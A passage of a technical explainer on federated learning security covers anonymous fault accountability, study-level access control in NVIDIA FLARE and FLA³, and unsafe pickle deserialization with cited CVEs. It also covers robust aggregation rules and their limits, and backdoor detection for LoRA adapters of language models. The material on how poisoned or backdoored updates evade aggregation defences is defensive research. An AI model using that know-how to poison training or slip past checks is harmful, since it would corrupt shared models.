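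Suppose an honest client has an accidental fault once in 1,000 rounds on average, and the faults are independent. Over 1,000 rounds it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one fault, so a rule that opens identities after a single fault would expose most honest clients. Requiring three faults ($q = 3$) lowers the chance of exposure to 8 per cent over 1,000 rounds, but it rises to 88 per cent over 5,000. VeilFL keeps counting faults until the operators adopt a new policy, so they need to choose $q$ based on how long training will last. A lasting defect, such as a faulty sensor, can also cause three faults in quick succession.

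The cryptography itself takes little computing time. On a laptop processor, a client needed a median of 2.11 milliseconds to create a submission, and a server needed 3.01 milliseconds to verify one, or 1.86 each in a batch of 1,000. VeilFL adds 1,248 bytes per submission across the two servers, and each committee's step took less than 4.3 milliseconds even when five of nine members had to contribute. These times exclude PINE, the network and the training, and Mishra and colleagues did not measure them on phones. A consortium will probably find it harder to recruit two independent committees and keep them available than to run the cryptography.

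VeilFL holds clients accountable only for the two faults it defines. Mishra and colleagues exclude Sybil registration, credential sharing by members, and harmful updates within the size limit. An insider whose poisoned updates stay within that limit commits no defined fault, so the committees have nothing to open. *AnoFel* excludes more, because it allows for clients that cheat at registration but assumes that registered clients send valid updates.

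### Banning a participant without naming it

*WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, 2026) also tolerates a set number of faults, but then bans the client without ever revealing its name. In each round, a client combines its registered ID with a fresh random number to produce a new credential, then sends the server both the credential and the number. If the client commits a fault, that pair goes on a blacklist. A client reaches the final list at its $q$-th fault.

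Before the next round, every client must prove that its ID is registered, that its new credential comes from that ID, and that its ID did not produce any credential on the final list. A banned client cannot prove the last point, however many new credentials it creates. The proofs hide the ID from the server. Lu and colleagues also allow appeals and make bans expire, which would help with the slow build-up of accidental faults.

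WhiteCloak needs no committees to open identities, but it requires more trust in a single server, which must follow the protocol and classify faults honestly. It also seems to offer less protection against the issuer than VeilFL, whose anonymity proof covers an attacker that holds the issuer's records. In WhiteCloak's registration, as Lu and colleagues describe it, the issuer records each client's ID. If the issuer also obtained the random numbers from the server, it could apparently recompute the credentials and match them to clients.

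Lu and colleagues tested WhiteCloak with 500 clients, 25 of them on the blacklist. On a text-prediction task, it added 1.77 seconds and 35.68 kilobytes per client to a round that already took 520 seconds. The blacklist proofs took 0.76 seconds of the added time, and removing rejected updates from the encrypted sum took 1.01 seconds. The times reported for VeilFL exclude the update check and the network, so they can't be compared with WhiteCloak's. Honest clients in WhiteCloak do more work as the server bans more offenders, whereas a VeilFL submission takes the same amount of work however many faults the log contains.

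The operator of a phone keyboard may only need to ban a bad phone, since it has little use for knowing whose phone it is. A hospital consortium may need to ask a member what went wrong, and WhiteCloak doesn't let it find out which member to ask. In both systems, a banned or identified attacker can return if the issuer gives it a second credential. WhiteCloak therefore requires the issuer to verify one unchangeable real identity per client, which is feasible for hospitals but brings back the original difficulty with phones.

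## Who may train, evaluate or submit code, and when is permission checked?

A credential shows that a hospital belongs to the consortium, but not what it may do in each study. Suppose a consortium runs three studies on one server. Hospital 4 trains the model in study A. In study B it is an observer, so it may test the model on its own patients' data but may not send updates. It has no part in study C. The same certificate identifies it in all three, so the server needs further rules to decide which of its requests to accept.

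### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and gives each member a role. The organisers might let a "participant" train and evaluate, and let an "observer" only evaluate. No single role for the whole platform fits hospital 4, because a participant could also train in B and C, and an observer could not train in A. The organisers could create separate roles for each study, such as "participant in A", but twenty studies would need forty roles, and somebody would have to withdraw the right ones on the day an approval ends.

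Attribute-based access control grants or denies each request based on facts about the requester, the action, the study and the time. A single rule can then cover every study: a hospital may train if it participates in the study named in its request and has current approval for that study.

| Hospital 4 asks to | Single role of "participant" | Attribute-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Train in A | Allowed | Allowed |
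| Train in B | Allowed by mistake | Refused |
| Evaluate in B | Allowed | Allowed |
| Train or evaluate in C | Allowed by mistake | Refused |

The two approaches combine easily, since a role can be one of the attributes. But the attribute-based rule depends on accurate records, and a wrong date or an outdated member list will produce a wrong decision.

### Six actions that need permission

- Joining a study gives a hospital the current model, which may itself be confidential. A company that pays for one study may not want the members of another to see its results.
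- Sending an update changes the shared model.
- Evaluating the model changes nothing directly, but a false score could persuade the operators to keep a bad model or discard a good one.
- Submitting training code determines what the hospitals' computers do with their records.
- Changing the aggregation rule can switch off a defence, for example by replacing robust aggregation with FedAvg.
- Releasing the model is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

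Hospitals' computers join studies, send updates and evaluate models. Researchers and administrators submit code, change the aggregation rule and release models, so the consortium needs permissions for people as well as institutions.

### Why code can be more dangerous than an update

A poisoned update has to pass through the server, which can limit its size or combine it with nine legitimate ones. Training code, however, runs inside the hospitals, where the patient records are kept, and has the same access as the training program. Malicious code could copy parts of those records into the updates the hospitals send.

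Malicious code submitted to all ten hospitals could also poison every update at once, giving the attacker all of the weight in the aggregate rather than the tenth they would have by controlling one hospital. Each update would come from an honest hospital with a valid signature, and robust aggregation would be of little use because there would be no honest majority to compare against.

An update can cause comparable damage only if the software that unpacks it has a flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records a similar flaw in NVIDIA FLARE, whose unsafe handling of untrusted data could let an attacker run code.

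Researchers often have good reasons to submit code, such as a new type of model or a different way of preparing the data, so a consortium that banned it would give up much of its research. One alternative is for someone at each hospital to approve the code first. OpenMined's *Data Owner*, a guide to federated learning with its SyftBox network, describes a system in which no code runs on the data owner's machine without approval. The protection then depends on how well the reviewer can spot harmful behaviour in what may be a long program.

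### NVIDIA FLARE leaves the decision to each site

NVIDIA FLARE makes custom code a separate permission, called "byoc" for "bring your own code". An older version did too, but the project's organisers controlled the policy. They configured users' roles when they set up the project, and the server enforced the policy for everybody, according to NVIDIA's *Authorization* page for that version. Since version 2.2.1, according to NVIDIA's *Federated Authorization*, each organisation has written its own policy and enforced it on its own computers. NVIDIA says the central server cannot override a site's decision.

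NVIDIA's *Identity Security* defines four roles for people:

- a project admin is responsible for the whole project;
- an org admin manages one organisation's sites;
- a lead researcher conducts studies;
- a member researcher observes them.

Each site has a policy file that sets conditions for each combination of role and right. A condition can require, for example, that the user works for the organisation that owns the site, or that the user submitted the job in question. If the file contains no condition for a command or its category, the site refuses the command.

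NVIDIA's sample policy lets any lead researcher submit a job, but allows custom code only from lead researchers in the site's own organisation. Suppose ten hospitals adopt it, and a lead researcher at hospital 1 submits a job with custom code for all ten. The server checks the researcher's right to submit and stores the job. When the job is due to run, each hospital checks under its own policy whether the researcher may submit it and use custom code. Hospital 1 accepts the job, and the other nine refuse it because the researcher works elsewhere. The second check is useful because some hospitals may be offline when the researcher submits the job, and a policy may change before it runs.

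The same sample gives the project admin every right at the site. If a hospital copies it unchanged, one person from outside can run custom code and shell commands on the hospital's computers, and so can anyone who steals that person's credentials. The sample also lets some member researchers submit jobs, although NVIDIA's definition of the role doesn't allow it. A hospital therefore has to read the policy file to find out what a role allows.

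FLARE refuses a command when no condition in its standard policy matches. A site can add its own security component, for instance to restrict which data sets a job may use, but FLARE permits the operation if that component records no result. A programming error that makes the component skip its check could therefore let a job through, so the component should record a refusal first and replace it with a permission only after every test has passed.

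Attackers may also get around the policies. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) records a vulnerability in FLARE's Dashboard, the website through which users and sites can register. An attacker could bypass its authorisation without logging in by altering a value that identifies a record. The vulnerability affects versions before 2.7.2. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

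### FLA³ checks permission in every round

FLARE's documented checks apply to commands and jobs. Training may continue for weeks after a site accepts a job, and the site's approval to use the data may end during that time. Zhang and colleagues designed FLA³, an extension of Flower, to handle this. They warn that a hospital whose ethics approval has expired could otherwise keep contributing unnoticed and put the whole study in breach of its rules.

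FLA³ uses XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a general standard for attribute-based policies, for its access rules. It separates the program that makes access decisions from the programs that enforce them. In FLA³, components of the Flower server send each request to a central decision program, which evaluates the policies and returns an answer. The organisers can therefore change a policy without rewriting the training software. XACML doesn't define what a study or a training round is, so Zhang and colleagues had to write the rules for these themselves.

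A request has four parts: the hospital $n$, the action $a$ (either training or evaluation), the study $\sigma$, and the time $\tau$. The decision program tests three conditions. The study must not have expired:

$$V_\sigma(\sigma,\tau):\quad \tau < \mathrm{expiry}(\sigma)$$

The hospital must be a member of that study, and its membership must not have expired:

$$V_m(n,\sigma,\tau):\quad n \in \mathrm{members}(\sigma)\ \text{and}\ \tau < \mathrm{expiry}_m(n,\sigma)$$

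The hospital must also have a suitable role:

$$V_r(n,a):\quad \begin{cases}\mathrm{role}(n) = \text{participant} & \text{if } a = \text{train}\\ \mathrm{role}(n) \in \{\text{participant},\ \text{observer}\} & \text{if } a = \text{evaluate}\end{cases}$$

The program permits the request only if all three hold:

$$\mathrm{Auth}(n,a,\sigma,\tau) = V_\sigma \wedge V_m \wedge V_r$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". For hospital 4, a request to train in study C fails on membership. A request to train in study B should fail on role, but $\mathrm{role}(n)$ in the published formula depends only on the hospital, so hospital 4 has the same role in every study. If that role is participant, the request passes all three tests. Zhang and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that a hospital may be a participant in one study and an observer in another, so the formula may simply omit the study. A consortium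 that implements the rule should use $\mathrm{role}(n,\sigma)$ instead.

FLA³ checks permission at three points: when a hospital's node registers with the server, when it asks to join a study, and in every round before the server combines the updates. At each point, the system refuses the request if a condition is false or if it cannot evaluate one, for example because the record has no expiry date. This approach, which engineers call failing closed, stops an attacker from getting in by leaving out a disqualifying attribute, but it can also exclude an honest hospital because of a clerical omission.

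### An approval that lapses between two rounds

Suppose hospital 4's approval for study A ends at midnight, but the study itself is approved for another three months. The server is due to combine the round 20 updates at 22:00 and the round 21 updates at 02:00.

| Check on hospital 4 | Round 20, 22:00 | Round 21, 02:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Study has not expired | Yes | Yes |
| Membership is current | Yes | No |
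| Role allows training | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Permit | Deny |

The server combines ten updates in round 20 and nine in round 21. Hospital 4's certificate is still valid in round 21, so its signature passes, and its update may be good. Checking permission only when the hospital joined would not have caught the change. If approval for the whole study had ended at midnight, all ten hospitals would have failed the first check and training would have stopped.

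Refusing the update at 02:00 keeps it out of the model, but hospital 4 may already have spent two hours training on patient records without approval. Zhang and colleagues count such training as unauthorised processing of personal data, even if the records never leave the hospital. To prevent it, the server would have to check permission before it sends out the model for each round, and the hospital's software would have to stop any training still running at midnight.

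The check also relies on the date in the record. If an ethics committee withdraws an approval early, FLA³ will keep permitting the hospital until somebody enters the change. It will also refuse a hospital whose renewal has been approved but not recorded.

### What the tests and the deployment establish

Zhang and colleagues tested the policies with 47 requests with known correct answers. Twenty-eight were baseline cases, mostly ordinary combinations of study, membership, role and action. The other 19 imitated attempts to get around the rules. Six left out an attribute, three contained malformed values and three repeated an attribute. The remaining seven covered attributes in the wrong category, unusual spellings of the input, times exactly on a boundary and an injected attribute. The decision program gave the expected answer in all 47 cases.

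The tests sent request documents directly to the decision program, so they show that the policies produce the decisions their designers intended, including for some awkward input. They didn't check whether the server always requests a decision before it combines updates, or whether it leaves out every hospital the program rejects. The designers also chose the attacks themselves, so an outsider might find one they had not considered.

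The researchers then installed FLA³ at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Hospital networks often block incoming connections, so the hospitals start every connection to the server. The installations are evidence that the software can run under different institutions' network rules. However, live training across these institutions was still waiting for approval, and the paper does not report how many requests the system permitted or refused there.

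The clinical results come from a simulation in which models predicted iron deficiency from routine blood counts, using 54,446 samples from 25 English donation centres. Models trained at single centres reached an average AUC of 0.845, and federated training raised it to 0.872, the same as training on all the data in one place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcing the rules did not make the predictions worse, but the experiment did not include a federated run without them. A permission check that admits every centre also cannot change the average. Predictions would get worse if the check refused a hospital whose patients differ from everybody else's, because the model would lose that hospital's data.

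FLA³'s threat model assumes attackers who have valid credentials but lack approval for the action they attempt. It excludes poisoned updates, which Zhang and colleagues leave to robust aggregation, so a hospital with current approval that reverses its labels will receive a permit in every round. The permissions still limit the damage from a stolen key. Someone who steals hospital 4's key should be able to poison study A but not B or C, provided the server looks up the hospital's role separately for each study.

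The two actions in the FLA³ formula also leave out submitting code. FLA³ sends each study's software to the hospitals as a bundle, so anyone allowed to submit that bundle can change what runs at every hospital in the study. The three conditions do not cover that person. Flower has its own authentication and authorisation for users who issue commands, so a consortium would have to set those permissions separately.

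### Do other frameworks still fix permissions at set-up?

Zhang and colleagues argue that existing frameworks cannot enforce this kind of permission during training. They write that FLARE configures authorisation at set-up and cannot restrict participation by study or end it automatically. They criticise Flower on similar grounds, although two of them work for Flower Labs, which develops it. Unregistering a hospital in Flower removes it from the whole federation instead of from one study.

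The criticism of FLARE is now partly out of date. An org admin can edit a site's local policy file, as NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management* describes. FLARE 2.8.0 introduced separate studies within one installation, each with its own sites and users, according to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0*. NVIDIA's documentation also describes how administrators can add or remove these sites and users through commands to a running server, though an org admin can enrol or remove only their own organisation's sites. The organisers could therefore enrol hospital 4's site in studies A and B but not C. FLARE would then reject any study C job that names hospital 4 as a site.

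The study definitions in NVIDIA's *Multi-Study Support* list sites and users but no end dates, so access does not expire automatically and somebody has to remove hospital 4 when its approval lapses. NVIDIA's documentation of the commands does not specify whether removing a site also stops it from contributing to a job that has already started. The server blocks deletion of a study while one of its jobs is running, so the operators would have to stop the job first. FLARE lets custom components respond to events during training, including one just before the server processes a submission. A consortium could use this to add its own check, but it would have to write and test the component itself.

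Removing a person can be harder than removing a site. A user's certificate may name the studies the user can enter, and this access lasts until the certificate expires, even if an administrator removes the user from the study's list. FLARE has no local list for blocking such a certificate. An administrator who enters a study through such a certificate can also add other users, if their role allows it, and those users keep their access after the administrator's certificate expires.

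In an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Multi-Study Support*, organisers could also give the same FLARE user different roles in different studies. In the current edition, a user's role always comes from their certificate and is the same in every study. A researcher who should submit jobs in study A but only observe study B would need a second identity, or each site would have to write the exception into its policy.

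Study permissions alone do not stop one study's code from reaching another study's data. When FLARE runs jobs as ordinary processes, each job inherits all the parent program's settings, including passwords and other secrets meant for other studies. NVIDIA describes the study settings in this mode as a convenience that does not isolate the studies. Sites that need isolation should run jobs in suitably configured Docker containers, which separate a program from the rest of the machine. NVIDIA recommends separate installations where organisations do not trust each other enough to share a server.

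## What does an update reveal without any test data?

A hospital with a valid certificate and current permission can still send a broken or harmful update. The server can catch some of these updates by examining the numbers in them, even if it has no patient records to test the model on.

### Names, shapes and finite values

The server can check an update's format against the model it sent out. A model's parameters are stored in named arrays called tensors. One might be named "layer1.weight" and contain 64 rows and 32 columns. An update should contain tensors with the same names, shapes and number format as the model's, and nothing else. Tertulino and colleagues' hospital model takes up about 17 kilobytes, so a server training it could refuse a 17-gigabyte submission before the file fills its memory.

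The server has to check explicitly that the arrays in an update have the same shapes as the model's, because numerical software often expands a smaller array to fit without reporting an error. If a hospital sends one number where the model has a row of 64, many libraries will add that number to all 64.

Every value must also be finite. Calculations such as zero divided by zero produce NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. A single NaN from one hospital therefore destroys that parameter in the shared model, even if it came from honest training that went wrong. A size limit can miss NaN, because "greater than" and "less than" comparisons with it are always false. A rule that rejects updates larger than 10 will let NaN through, but a rule that accepts only updates of at most 10 will not. Finite values can also add up to infinity. The largest number in a common 16-bit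 format is 65,504, so adding two values of 60,000 gives infinity unless the server uses a wider format for the sum.

These checks don't depend on how much honest hospitals differ, so they rarely reject a good update. But they don't stop an attacker who sends a poisoned update in the correct format.

### Files that run code when loaded

The server has to load an update's file before it can check any tensor, and some formats let an attacker run code during loading. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions, so a server that unpickles a malicious update may run the attacker's program before it reads the first parameter. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) calls formats like pickle code-based, in contrast to data-based formats,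 which only describe what they contain.

Several federated learning frameworks have had this weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) records that NVIDIA FLARE versions before 2.1.2 used pickle to transport their certificate authority's credentials. An unprivileged attacker on the network might have been able to run code through the component that establishes identity. GitLab's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) describes another pickle vulnerability with similar consequences in versions before 2.1.4.

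NVFLARE's *Message Serialization* describes FOBS, FLARE's own replacement for pickle, which it now uses to exchange messages. FOBS uses MessagePack, a format for simple types such as numbers, text and lists. For other classes of object, it uses a registered decomposer, which is code that breaks the object into simple parts and rebuilds it on arrival. FOBS supplies decomposers automatically for some general kinds of classes, and raises an error if an object has none.

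Even so, the 2026 FLARE vulnerability that could let an attacker run code was in FOBS itself. According to MITRE, it affects all versions before 2.7.2 and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The attacker needs only low privileges, which an insider may well have. The vulnerability record, published in April 2026, listed no known exploitation a day later.

Other frameworks have had similar problems. NVD's *CVE-2023-23930* records that vantage6, another federated learning system, used pickle by default before version 4.0.0, although users could choose JSON, a data-based format. OSV's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) describes a flaw in how FedML's server loads incoming messages in versions up to 0.8.9, which an attacker may be able to exploit remotely. The vendor did not respond to the report. Di Gennaro, Zanero and Carminati (2026), in *A Study on the Security Risks of Model Sharing*, find that old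 formats without built-in protection are still widespread in federated learning. They add that participants are also at risk, because they have to load the model the server sends them.

A server that already has the model's structure needs only numbers from each hospital, so it can use a much simpler format, such as Safetensors. A Safetensors file contains a JSON header that lists the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the files contain nothing executable and that a 100-megabyte limit on the header stops a malformed file from exhausting memory. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) also concludes that this layout rules out code execution.

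The program that reads the file still has to be correct. Trail of Bits (2023) audited the safetensors library and found that it did not check the stated positions of tensors against the total size of the data. The audit also found ambiguities in the JSON header that could lead two programs to read the same file differently, which is dangerous if a server uses one program to check an update and another to aggregate it. The tool for converting PyTorch files could also run arbitrary code, so a server gains little by accepting pickle files and converting them itself.

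PyTorch also offers a restricted pickle loader that accepts only tensors and simple types. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* shows that an attacker could still run code through it in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a flaw fixed in version 2.6.0. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in tools advertised as loading models securely, and concluded that a file format cannot guarantee safety. Those tools restore complete models, including their structure, which gives an attacker more to exploit than a list of numbers would.

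### One parameter from five hospitals

Suppose five equally weighted hospitals send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for one parameter. All five values are finite and correctly formatted, but their mean is 10.84, far from what four of the hospitals sent.

The coordinate-wise median is less sensitive to the 50. For each parameter, the server sorts the values and takes the middle one, here 1.1. If $u_{i,j}$ is the value that hospital $i$ sends for parameter $j$, the result is

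$$\tilde{u}_j = \mathrm{median}(u_{1,j}, \ldots, u_{n,j})$$

A trimmed mean drops the $b$ lowest and $b$ highest values and averages the rest:

$$\bar{u}_j = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} u_{(i),j}$$

where $u_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th value in sorted order. With $b = 1$, the server drops 0.9 and 50 and again gets 1.1. In their basic forms, both rules ignore declared sample counts, so a clinic with 100 patients has as much say as a hospital with 100,000.

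Norm clipping limits the size of each update before the server averages them. The norm $\lVert u_i \rVert$ is the length of the update as a whole, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If it exceeds a limit $C$, the server scales every value down by the same factor:

$$u_i' = u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

If hospitals send complete parameters, the server first subtracts the current shared model so that the limit applies to the size of the change. For a model with only this parameter and a limit of 2, clipping reduces the 50 to 2 and leaves the other values unchanged, so the mean becomes 1.24.

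A server can therefore respond to the 50 in different ways.

| Response | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Discards the 50 and averages the other four | 1.05 |
| Clip | Shrinks the 50 to 2 and averages all five | 1.24 |
| Outvote | Keeps the 50 and takes the median | 1.1 |

The choice between rejection, clipping and the median matters most when an unusual update comes from an honest participant. Suppose the fifth value is 3, from a hospital with unusual patients. If the server rejects it, the model learns nothing from those patients in that round. Clipping preserves the direction of the hospital's update but reduces its influence. The median is 1.1 whether the hospital sent 3 or 50, so the server accepts the update but makes little use of its contents. Operators can investigate a rejection, but the median doesn't flag any participant, so this can continue for months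 without anyone noticing.

If three of the five hospitals send 50 and the other two send 0.9 and 1.0, the median is 50 and the trimmed mean with $b = 1$ is 33.67. Clipping each update to 2 still keeps the mean at 1.58, because the limit applies however many attackers there are. But the three attackers can push in the same direction in every round, so their small effects accumulate.

Attackers who know the rule can also choose their values to avoid standing out. If the 1.2 in the original five values came from a second attacker who wants the parameter to rise, the three honest hospitals would have a median of 1.0, and the two attackers would have raised it to 1.1. None of these rules would single out the 1.2, because it is as close to its nearest neighbour as the honest values are to theirs. A shift of 0.1 may be harmless in one parameter, but if attackers shift all 4,225 parameters of the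 hospital model by 0.1, each in a direction they choose, the model moves a distance of 0.1 × √4,225 = 6.5.

The median can also discard useful learning when nobody attacks. Suppose three hospitals each need to change a different parameter by 1, and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for every parameter is 0, so the model doesn't change.

### Krum

Krum avoids this mixing by choosing one complete update. Blanchard and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as their proof that one participant can control a weighted sum. The operators decide on the largest number of attackers, $f$, that they want to withstand among $n$ participants. For each update, the server finds the $n - f - 2$ closest others, a set called $N_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

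$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

The server takes the update with the lowest score as the result of the round. For the five example values and $f = 1$, each score uses two neighbours. The scores are 0.05 for 0.9 and 1.2, 0.02 for 1.0 and 1.1, and about 4,773 for 50. The server picks 1.0 or 1.1, using a fixed rule to break the tie.

Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, which ensures that every malicious update has at least two honest ones among the neighbours that determine its score. Without this condition, attackers could get scores near zero by sending nearly identical updates, and Krum would select one of them. Under this condition, ten hospitals can plan for up to three attackers. Three attackers among five hospitals break it, and if all three send 50, Krum with $f = 1$ picks 50.

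Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee also requires honest updates to be similar. It assumes that they are independent random draws from one distribution with average $g$, and that

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma$ the typical spread of honest values for one parameter, and $\eta(n,f)$ a factor that grows with the number of attackers. For ten participants and three attackers, $\eta$ is about 9.1, so the typical distance between an honest update and the average must be less than about a ninth of the average's length. This condition is hard to meet when hospitals' death rates differ as much as they do in Tertulino and colleagues' simulation. Krum may still work when the condition fails, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

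Choosing one update also means ignoring nine hospitals out of ten in each round. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates, which uses more of the data but gives an attacker more chances to be included.

### Comparing histories with FoolsGold

FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues designed against Sybil identities, relies on a different clue. Identities that one attacker runs for one purpose tend to push the model in the same direction round after round. The server adds up each participant's updates into a history, $H_i = \sum_t u_i^t$, and compares the directions of the histories by cosine similarity:

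$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert\,\lVert H_j \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if two histories point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 if they are at right angles. In simplified form, a participant's weight is $1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, so it depends on the participant's closest match. Suppose three participants have the histories (3, 4), (6, 8) and (4, −3). The first two point in the same direction and each get a weight of 0, although one is twice as long. The third is at right angles to both and gets a weight of 1. The full method also adjusts the scores of honest participants that happen to resemble an attacker.

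FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority, which is an advantage where an attacker can easily create many identities. But it assumes that honest participants differ from one another more than the attacker's identities do. Two honest hospitals with similar patients can therefore look like Sybils, and a single insider with an unusual aim can keep its full weight. Krum works best when honest updates are alike, so the two methods need nearly opposite conditions.

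The server must also recognise the same participant from one round to the next. It can do this for hospitals with certificates, but phones that help train a model only once have no history to compare. VeilFL's pseudonyms change every round, which prevents the comparison.

### Filtering with FLAME

FLAME, a defence against backdoors that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2022, combines rejection and clipping. The server first compares the directions of each pair of submitted models by computing $1 - \cos$ of the angle between them. An attacker cannot change this measure by scaling a submission up or down. The server then uses the HDBSCAN clustering algorithm to look for a group that contains more than half of the participants, and rejects every submission outside it.

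The server next clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates in that round. Updates usually get shorter as training proceeds, and the median falls with them, so operators don't need to guess a fixed limit. Finally, the server averages the clipped updates and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that survived the earlier steps, though too much noise would make the model less accurate.

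With ten hospitals, the group must have at least six members. FLAME assumes that attackers are in the minority and that honest submissions point in roughly similar directions. If six general hospitals and four children's hospitals train together, the filter could reject all four children's hospitals even when there is no attack. The shared model would then work less well for children, and those hospitals' next updates might look even more unusual.

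### What a breakdown point guarantees

Statisticians measure an aggregation rule's resilience by its breakdown point, the share of values an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. One value is enough for an unclipped mean. The median withstands any share below one half, and a trimmed mean withstands as many malicious values as it drops from each end.

| Rule | Attackers it is meant to withstand among ten | What it needs from honest updates |
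|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | Nothing, if there is no attack |
| Norm clipping | Any number, but each keeps some influence | Few useful updates longer than the limit |
| Trimmed mean, $b = 2$ | 2 | Values close together for each parameter |
| Median | 4 | Values close together for each parameter |
| Krum | 3 | Whole updates close together |
| FoolsGold | No fixed number | Histories that point in different directions |
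| FLAME | 4 | More than half pointing in similar directions |

As long as attackers are in the minority, the median for each parameter lies between the lowest and highest honest values. If 50 is already above every honest value, an attacker who sends 50 million instead gets the same result.

But the range of honest values may be wide. Suppose three honest hospitals with very different patients send 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0, and two attackers send 50. The attackers triple the median, from 1.0 to 3.0, even though the attack is below the breakdown point and the result is a value that an honest hospital sent. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that uneven data undermine robust aggregation, and this example shows one reason.

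A breakdown point also doesn't measure how the model behaves. A backdoor may need only small changes to many parameters, all within the range of honest updates. The limit is on submissions rather than institutions, so the median's guarantee depends on the issuer keeping out Sybil identities.

Researchers have to judge by experiment how much harm is possible below the breakdown point. Their results are difficult to compare because, as Raj and colleagues note, studies use different data sets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures. A rule that did well on photographs divided evenly among participants may do badly on data from ten specialised hospitals.

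### Adapters for language models

All these rules assume that an update directly contains the changes to the model. For language models, that is often untrue. Such models can have billions of parameters, so participants often train a small add-on, or adapter, and leave the original model unchanged. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For each table of weights $W$ that it modifies, participants train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change:

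$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the two matrices together contain only 65,536. The server can check their names, shapes and values as before, but their product, $BA$, determines the effect on the model. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that systems which never check the product can accept matrices that look harmless separately but have a harmful effect together.

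Separate size limits give only loose protection. The norm of $BA$ can be as large as the norm of $B$ times the norm of $A$, so a limit of 10 on each matrix allows a change of up to 100. The server can measure the product itself without computing all 16.8 million numbers, because

$$\lVert BA \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((B^{\top}B)(AA^{\top})\big)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Both matrices in brackets have only eight rows and eight columns. A similar formula gives the distance or angle between two participants' products, so Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME's filter could all work with the actual changes at little extra cost. The coordinate-wise median needs the full products.

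Checking each product still leaves a gap if the server averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately. With two participants, the combined change is

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2}{4}$$

The terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$ multiply one participant's matrix by the other's, and neither participant trained or submitted those products. If the matrices are single numbers, with $B_1 = A_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = A_2 = 3$, the average of the two participants' own products is 5, but the server gets 4 because it averages $B$ and $A$ separately. The server could average the products instead, although the result may no longer fit into an adapter of rank 8. It could also give every participant the same fixed $A$ and let them train only $B$, so that averaging $B$ gives the same result as averaging the products, which makes the adapter less flexible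 but easier to check.

Even the correct matrix product may not reveal what an adapter does. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that LoRA weights are hard to inspect directly for hidden backdoors. The warning is about adapters that people download and use, often without formal review. A federated server has an advantage because it can compare several adapters for the same model.

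*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical defences fail on LoRA updates, but malicious and benign updates still form distinguishable patterns. Its defence uses a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart and reduce the influence of suspicious ones. In experiments with several language models and different shares of attackers, this consistently made training more robust without making the model less useful.

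The probe is trained on examples of harmful updates, so its success against the attacks in these experiments does not establish that it would detect a new one. It also transfers poorly to other models, because the same training data can produce different patterns in a different model, or even in another saved version of the same model. The patterns also drift during long training, so a fixed probe may become less reliable in later rounds. Operators would probably have to retrain the probe from time to time with new examples of harmful updates for the current model.

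## Can an update be tested on data before it is accepted?

Statistical rules compare an update's numbers with those of other updates, but they don't measure what the update does to the model's predictions. A server with some test data can measure this directly. It adds the update to a copy of the current model, runs the old and new versions on the same examples, and compares their loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the correct answers. If $\theta$ is the current model, $u$ the update and $D$ the test data, the update's score is

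$$s(u) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta + u, D)$$

A positive score means the update improved the model. The server can accept every update that scores above a threshold and either reject the rest or give them less weight. The test examples should be held out, meaning nobody trains on them, because a model can memorise examples without getting better at new ones.

### An honest hospital that fails the test

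Suppose the server holds data on 1,000 test admissions, 10 of them involving a rare disease. The current model's average loss is 0.48 on the common cases and 2.48 on the rare ones, or 0.500 overall. Three hospitals send updates.

| Update from | Loss on common cases | Loss on rare cases | Overall loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hospital | 0.46 | 2.46 | 0.480 | +0.020 |
| Hospital with reversed labels | 0.54 | 2.54 | 0.560 | −0.060 |
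| Rare-disease centre | 0.50 | 1.28 | 0.508 | −0.008 |

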